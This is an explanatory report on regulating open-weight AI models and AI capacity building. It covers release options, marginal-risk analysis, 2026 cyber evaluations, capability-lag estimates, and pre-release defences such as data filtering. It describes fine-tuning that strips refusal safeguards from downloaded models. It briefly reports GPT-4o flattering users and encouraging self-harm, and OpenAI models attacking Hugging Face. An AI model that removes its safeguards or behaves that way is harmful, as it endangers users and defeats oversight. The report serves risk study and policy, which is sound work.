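# Regulating Open-Weight AI Models and AI Capacity Building

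## What are open-weight models and AI capacity building, and why do they raise separate regulatory questions?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has chosen to publish its weights, the numbers learned during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. AI capacity building usually refers to programmes, funded largely by public and donor money, that give a country the skills, computing power, data, models or institutions it needs to use and govern AI. Both fit awkwardly into existing laws and agreed schemes that put duties on developers of advanced AI, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, because many of those duties make sense only for a company that trains a powerful model and keeps running it.

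### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers with its weights, and arrives at a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Training sets the weights. A computer compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The finished weights are stored in a file, which is most of what the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

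A user needs more than the weights to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The user also needs hardware, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's most capable open-weight model as "3T-class", meaning that it has roughly three trillion weights, too many to run on a laptop.

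Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A university can use it to teach a model a language that the developer neglected. Regulators care about fine-tuning because it can also teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Some safeguards are behaviours trained into the weights, such as refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen. Others, such as account checks and filters on requests and answers, run on the developer's servers. A person who downloads the weights doesn't receive the server-side safeguards and can try to train the refusals away. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in the weights survives attempts to remove it. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a released model and uses or redistributes the result.

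Distillation, a related technique, trains one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer copy part of a closed model's ability without obtaining the weights.

### The range of release options

Developers have more options than "open" and "closed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, and people usually call the first four closed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds arrangements in which only approved people get access. The combined options, excluding models that never leave the company, are roughly as follows.

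| Option | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Use or test the model under set conditions, once approved | GLM-5.3 in its first stage |
| Closed interface | Send requests and receive answers through an app or a programming interface | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Closed interface with fine-tuning | Also train a private variant on the developer's servers | GPT-5 |
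| Gated download | Download the weights, once approved | No prominent current example |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the weights, within the licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Open-source AI | Also study the training data and code, and rebuild the model | Olmo 3 |

A developer can move through several of these in turn. In a staged release, the developer opens access to successively larger groups before making the weights public. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then a wider public got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

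The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse, partly because companies and journalists call almost any downloadable model "open source". Olmo 3 does qualify as open source, because its developer, the American non-profit institute Ai2 (2025), released the full training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens (the fragments mentioned above). Its entry in the European Open Source AI Index links to the weights, the training code and the data for both the initial training and the fine-tuning. With most open-weight models, the data and the training code stay private. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that an organisation with only the weights can keep using the model and fine-tune it, but cannot rebuild it from a different mix of data, change the training objective or try another architecture. If the original developer stops publishing new versions, the organisation cannot build a successor from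 the weights alone. James Landay, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls weights without data "open distribution" and reserves "open" for something close to Olmo.

These definitions matter because drafters use the terms in legal texts. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open-source, and about whether a licence that restricts use disqualifies it. The table in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts a model as open-source when its weights and *some* of the components needed to reproduce it are public, a looser test than Landay's. A rule that exempted "open-source models" would cover either a handful of research projects or a good part of the industry, depending on the definition.

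### Release runs in one direction

On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it was available only on Moonshot's own interface and that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) later reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform (a service that stores weights for download or runs models for customers). Moonshot could have released the weights at any time, but it cannot make the model closed again.

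A developer who offers a model through an interface can update its filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for suspicious use or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) sets out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer loses these controls once the model's weights are published. Hugging Face can delete its copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. When the operator of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

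Individual misusers also need little skill. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for ordinary users to download. Gated download is a weaker protection than it looks for a similar reason. Once approved, a recipient has a copy that the developer cannot reach, and only a contract restricts how they use it.

Open and closed models do differ in these respects, but people sometimes overstate the difference. The UN panel rates a closed developer's ability to limit misuse as the highest available "but currently insufficient". Customers have also used fine-tuning services to override safeguards on hosted models. Thieves could turn a closed model into something like an open one by stealing its weights, although there was no confirmed public case of this up to December 2025.

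### Why existing duties fit badly

Some duties apply before release, such as testing the model, writing documentation and publishing a safety policy. These duties can be applied to open-weight models without much trouble, and they make up a large share of what legislators have enacted so far. For the misuse risks that Zhang studied (weapons of mass harm and cyberattacks), governments have mostly required transparency and left the technical measures to companies.

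Open-weight models are hard to regulate through duties that continue after release, such as monitoring use, banning abusive customers, reporting incidents or withdrawing a model that proves dangerous. Tse and colleagues searched an earlier general framework, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, for steps that depend on the developer's continuing control. For models in the middle band of risk, the framework had relied on identity checks for users, limits on the interface's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All of these require the developer to control access to the model. Developers lose that control after an open-weight release, so a law that extended such duties to open weights would require the impossible and would in effect ban these releases, whether or not legislators intended to.

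Duties that still apply to open-weight models can require different work. A tester can judge a closed model as the company runs it, with filters and monitoring switched on. For an open-weight model, the tester has to consider what a well-resourced modifier could get out of the weights, which means trying to remove the safeguards and measuring what the model can then do. It is also unclear who is responsible if a modifier in one country removes the safeguards and a user in another causes harm with the result, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

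Almost everything therefore depends on the decision to release, which is made before publication and cannot be corrected afterward. Two quantities matter to that decision. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag helps show how close published weights come to the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier than that might suggest. In October 2026, Willison recorded a score of 55 for it on an independent index, where the best closed model listed, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. That index measures general ability, though, so a small gap in scores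 does not establish how dangerous a model is.

### What capacity building consists of

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, describes what countries lack. Its list comes down to five components:

- **Skills.** Building new models, adapting existing ones and using AI tools in ordinary work call for different training, and a country may need only the last two.
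- **Computing power.** Adapting a model takes modest capacity, while creating an advanced one takes infrastructure on a very large scale. Either way the machines need electricity, storage and a stable connection.
- **Data.** Many countries struggle to collect and maintain datasets in their own languages, or for fields such as agriculture and health.
- **Models.** Developing one from nothing is slow and costly, and licences for proprietary models can be expensive.
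- **Public institutions.** Somebody has to write a strategy, supervise its execution and regulate. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy; among the least developed countries the figure was 84 per cent.

The UN panel groups much the same material under infrastructure, talent and governance, and stresses that capacity means more than access. A country can have access to every chatbot on the market and still be unable to test or adapt any of them, or to influence how companies build them. Countries also start from very unequal positions. In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15 per cent, and all other countries together held 10 per cent.

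Rules on developers' duties mostly don't apply to capacity building. A course for civil servants doesn't train a frontier model, and a shared data centre for universities ordinarily doesn't either. The regulatory questions about capacity building concern the terms of a transfer: who pays, what the recipient may do with what it receives, and whether the supplier should attach safety conditions. These questions are separate from whether a company may publish a model's weights.

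### Where the two subjects meet

AI capacity building depends partly on access to trained models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so publishing them is by far the cheapest way to share a model. The Secretary-General's report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. To leave the lowest tier, a country needs a minimum of computing, data, skills and "the ability to reuse pre-trained models". A ministry that wants to adapt such a model and keep it needs the weights. Otherwise it depends on a fine-tuning service that a foreign company, or that company's government, can switch off. Rules on releasing weights therefore also affect access to models in countries that had no part in writing those rules.

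The producer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access to it, which alarms security officials but appeals to those building AI capacity. The UN panel lists this as an advantage for sovereignty, along with the ability to keep sensitive data local. Stanford HAI gives a recent example of how users can lose access to a model when they don't hold its weights. In 2026, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and customers who relied on them had no copy to fall back on.

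Using open-weight models safely also depends on capacity building. A health ministry that fine-tunes an open-weight model on local medical notes becomes a downstream modifier, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. The ministry would need people who could detect this. The UN panel accordingly wants significant capacity building so that communities can adapt and assess open models safely.

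Diplomats have already linked the two subjects. A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building noted both the benefits of open models in spreading AI and their potential risks. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the scientific panel and an annual governance dialogue, listed capacity gaps and open AI models as separate topics. The United Nations page for the dialogue then placed both in one cluster, "Bridging AI divides", where open models appear alongside computing power and skills for developing countries. It put safe, secure and trustworthy AI in a different cluster.

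## How much risk does publishing the weights add?

Publishing a capable model's weights adds a measurable cybersecurity risk, and the evidence for this has improved a lot over the past two years. In biology, the potential harm is greater but the evidence is weaker. Estimates of both risks depend heavily on what the release is compared with.

### The marginal-risk method

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the test that still frames this argument. They objected that many warnings about open models did not show that the models made anything worse. For example, the accurate information a model gives about pandemic pathogens is also on the internet. Their test has six steps, adapted from threat analysis in security engineering, and they tried it on programs that search software for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit.

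1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had tools that hunt for flaws automatically, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections, run the same tools on their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws.
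4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They could build language models into their own tools, and some had begun to.
6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

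Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be low. But the same six steps pointed to a considerable marginal risk for altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent, because open image models let people with no skill produce such pictures, there were already documented victims, and some of the models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but they were insufficient to show that open weights had increased the danger.

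The fourth step needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the answer. A good model may offer much more than a search engine but almost nothing beyond other open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with releasing the same model only through an interface, but they warn against assuming that the interface is safe, since its filters fail too.

The method also isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights. It can't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

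### Small steps add up

A more serious weakness of judging models by marginal risk is that small increases add up over several releases. Nobody can recall a published model, so each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose five models are released, each scoring four percentage points above the previous baseline on a test of dangerous skills. Every developer can accurately report a small marginal risk, yet the fifth model scores 20 points above the original baseline. A rule based only on the latest increase would allow all five.

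OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. While OpenAI was preparing to publish gpt-oss, they tested the most dangerous version of it they could make. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests and to perform as well as possible at biology and hacking.

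In biology, the modified model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, by one point on one test and did worse on the others that OpenAI ran. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open-weight model, and about the same as o3. The modified model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The extra training hardly helped with hacking. No model, including o3, could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints.

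These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was biased. They did not give the rival open-weight models this training, so the rivals' worst case was probably worse than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss looks like a bigger step than it was. They also cautioned that a series of releases could push open-weight models to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements", and asked developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

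The study remains useful for its method. Its reassuring findings about hacking are out of date.

### What the 2026 cyber tests found

The most careful measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

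AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. A technically minded novice could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

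On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

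The open-weight models were also much cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so an attacker could make more than forty attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. AISI calculated these figures from developers' advertised prices and ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so actual costs may differ. But estimates of marginal risk should include price, because a cheap model lets a criminal attack many more targets.

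AISI acknowledges several limits to its study. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. The study also tested only hacking skills. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and the study could not show how soon open-weight models would follow.

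Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, was an early indication. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
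| Full takeovers of the network, out of 10 runs | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Attacks giving full control of the target program, out of 41 flaws in Chrome's engine | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the leaders and clearly ahead of the previous best open-weight model. The single complete takeover shows that the model can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own, once somebody has given it a way in. The evaluation was preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark. The evaluators also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security firm Irregular, found the same pattern. Kimi K3 improved markedly on GLM-5.2 but had no verified solutions on the firm's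 hardest set of problems.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but much worse at hacking. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset copied from its models would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation is a guess based on an accusation, but if it is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones.

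Z.AI took a more direct approach with GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026. The company let the model practise finding vulnerabilities during training, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, saying that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Irregular's results also suggest that the model can carry out complex attacks.

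Safeguards do little to change this because, as CAISI notes, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass them.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of the capability lag range from about two to ten months. The newest is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, and Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, use a version limited to hacking. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each model can finish, measured in hours of human work. Lyptus Research did the same for hacking tasks in a study that The Decoder covered. *How far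 behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

| Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
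| Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, length of task | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

The difference between public and private tests probably matters most to a regulator. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has seen the questions looks better than it is. If open-weight developers benefit more from this, public tests understate how far open-weight models lag.

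The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The lag can be shorter in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, which put it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking on those tests.

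Even for general ability, the choice of tests can greatly change the measured gap between open and closed models. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, 71 days behind the closed frontier. Its release came 71 days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using its own basket of tests, says that open models matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, which makes the lag seven months rather than ten weeks. Scores that developers choose for themselves are even less reliable. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading closed models on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, while Lee and Barry, using a broader index, put it half a year behind.

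The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Raschka gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. An increase from 64 days in November to 93 days in December therefore doesn't show that open-weight developers are slowing down. Trend lines are a poor guide for the same reason. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the gap on a single index to predict that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that day.

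All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka mentions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His figures are therefore a poor measure of how far ahead the leading companies are, but a reasonable measure of how much time ordinary defenders have, since defenders can't use unreleased models either.

### How long defenders have

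AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets similar ones.

Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Based on AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between 7 August and 7 November. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks. That would put their release on 28 August, 143 days, or a little under five months, after the Mythos announcement.

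It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 is an equivalent, though Fasano and colleagues treat it as one. Counting Lee and Barry's 6 to 7 months back from its release would match it to closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. So 143 days is probably the short end of the range.

A well-run software project with access to the best model can fix many flaws in five months. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so the April total was about fourteen times the earlier monthly rate. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found across all the Glasswing partners.

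A fix for a flaw protects nobody until people install it, and the blogger jyn argues that getting it installed is now the hard part. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the change shows them where the flaw was. Turning that information into a working attack used to need scarce specialists. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it. For six Firefox releases, the model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. In earlier tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows.

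The lag therefore helps defenders deal with existing flaws but hardly helps with new ones. Once an open-weight model can read a fix and use it to write an attack, defenders have only the time between publishing the fix and getting it onto people's machines, however long the lag was.

Vaccines take longer to develop than the lag of 4 to 7 months allows. Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast, yet about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first Western authorisations in December. Governments have since backed a target of 100 days for a future pandemic, which would fit within the lag. Even so, this comparison overstates how much the lag helps, because vaccine developers cannot start until they know which pathogen they face. Mozilla could use Mythos Preview to find the same flaws that an attacker would later find, but vaccine makers have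 no comparable list of pathogens to work through. The useful preparation in biology is therefore more general: disease surveillance, stockpiles, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

### Who gains more from wide access?

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need capable models at least as much as attackers do. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

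Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2 in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry, a software company quoted in the same report, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to frontier quality. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks criminals gain most from being able to run a model privately. An attacker who uses a closed model risks losing the account or leaving evidence with the company. Running a model on a private machine avoids those risks, and one person could manage a team of hacking agents.

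Delangue and Papadatos seem to have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face employs engineers who can deploy a very large model during an attack, but most hospitals don't. The biggest software makers already had Mythos Preview in April, so GLM-5.3 added little for them, while it gave criminals a great deal. Smaller companies and public bodies outside Glasswing did benefit from it. The sixth step of the 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers. That still holds for large companies with closed models but looks doubtful for everyone else.

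Attackers probably gain more than defenders in the first months after a release, when many machines still lack the fixes. Over several years, defenders could gain the advantage, because attackers can no longer exploit a flaw that everyone has fixed. The evidence for either view consists mostly of laboratory tests, forum posts and a few anecdotes. A count of real break-ins that used open-weight models would be more useful than all of this evidence.

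The argument that wide access helps defenders is much weaker in biology than in software. Programmers can usually fix a flaw once they learn of it, but doctors who learn how somebody might make a pathogen still need a treatment, which takes time to develop, test and manufacture. Most useful work in medicine and public health doesn't require this dangerous knowledge.

How much attackers gain is less clear. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work. Those studies tested models that are now very old. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues found that their modified model could beat human experts on some written questions, though not at correcting protocols.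 The 2026 evidence is slight. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, which shows that its safeguards are weaker, but not that its answers would get a novice closer to a weapon.

In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by the same 4 to 10 months as in other fields, they would have reached that level between November 2025 and May 2026. This timing is rough, and none of the lag estimates measures biology, so they don't show whether open-weight models have reached that level.

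## What can developers do before release to reduce the risk?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to withstand tampering, keep risky abilities in a part of the model that stays private, or release the model in stages. Filtering has the best test results so far, but those results come from small models and mostly concern biology. Researchers don't yet know how well filtering would limit hacking skills, the area where the measured risk is clearest.

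### Why protection has to come before publication

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Of these protections, only the refusal training is built into the weights that people download.

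A developer can't take back a model after publishing its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the contrasting example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

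Refusal training is also fragile. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make safeguards harder to remove. Tse and colleagues report that the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, widens as models get larger. Relying on refusals is therefore riskier for developers of larger models.

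### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and train the model not to use it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested what happens when the model never learns the material. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text. The others got a version without documents on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help with both medicine and weapons. The full filter had three steps:

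1. An existing language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed this search and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reviewed the rest and picked out the ones to discard.

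The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, roughly 8 to 9 per cent of the total. This crude approach certainly removed a lot of harmless biology text.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. So the team also used stricter versions, including one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on subjects other than biology did not appear to drop.

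The more important test was whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. The team trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The models remained substantially resistant, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled on harmful subjects. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. With circuit breaking, a user such as a health ministry could therefore remove the safeguard accidentally.

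Knowledge that a model never learned is hard to add later because fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already contains. If a model has learned virology and then learned to refuse questions about it, a little more training can bring the virology back. If virology was filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to supply it, which takes a large collection of good documents and somebody able to judge them. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only the harmless end of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker's main difficulty would be good data rather than computing power, since their own longest attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, call it unclear whether data is a meaningful obstacle.

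Filtering training data fails when someone supplies the missing information while using the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool gains little from the model. That is a fair point about looking up facts, but a capable model might also explain the paper and combine it with others. Human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using supplied text, but none of the defences survived a test that combined supplied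 text with fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on leading models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the models in this study. The team also had not trained its models to hold conversations or act as agents. Larger models may learn more from what the filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace's team at OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so the filter's details may matter a lot.

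Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for removing attitudes. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge.

### Why hacking skills are harder to filter out

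Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology, because hacking skills overlap so much with useful ones. Casper and colleagues listed this as an open question in March 2026, with offensive hacking and defensive security as their example. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test a theory about why it fails has much of what it needs to find a security flaw. A developer who wants a model to be excellent at programming can't filter out all of those skills.

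A filter on the initial training text would have missed GLM-5.3's improvement at building working attacks, because the model acquired that ability through practice in later training. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. The model's score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.AI deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not mean to improve its ability to exploit them so much.

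Hacking skills would probably also be easier to restore. Scarce data may help protect a filtered biology model, but hacking data is easier to find because security researchers publish a lot of their work.

### Training the model to resist tampering

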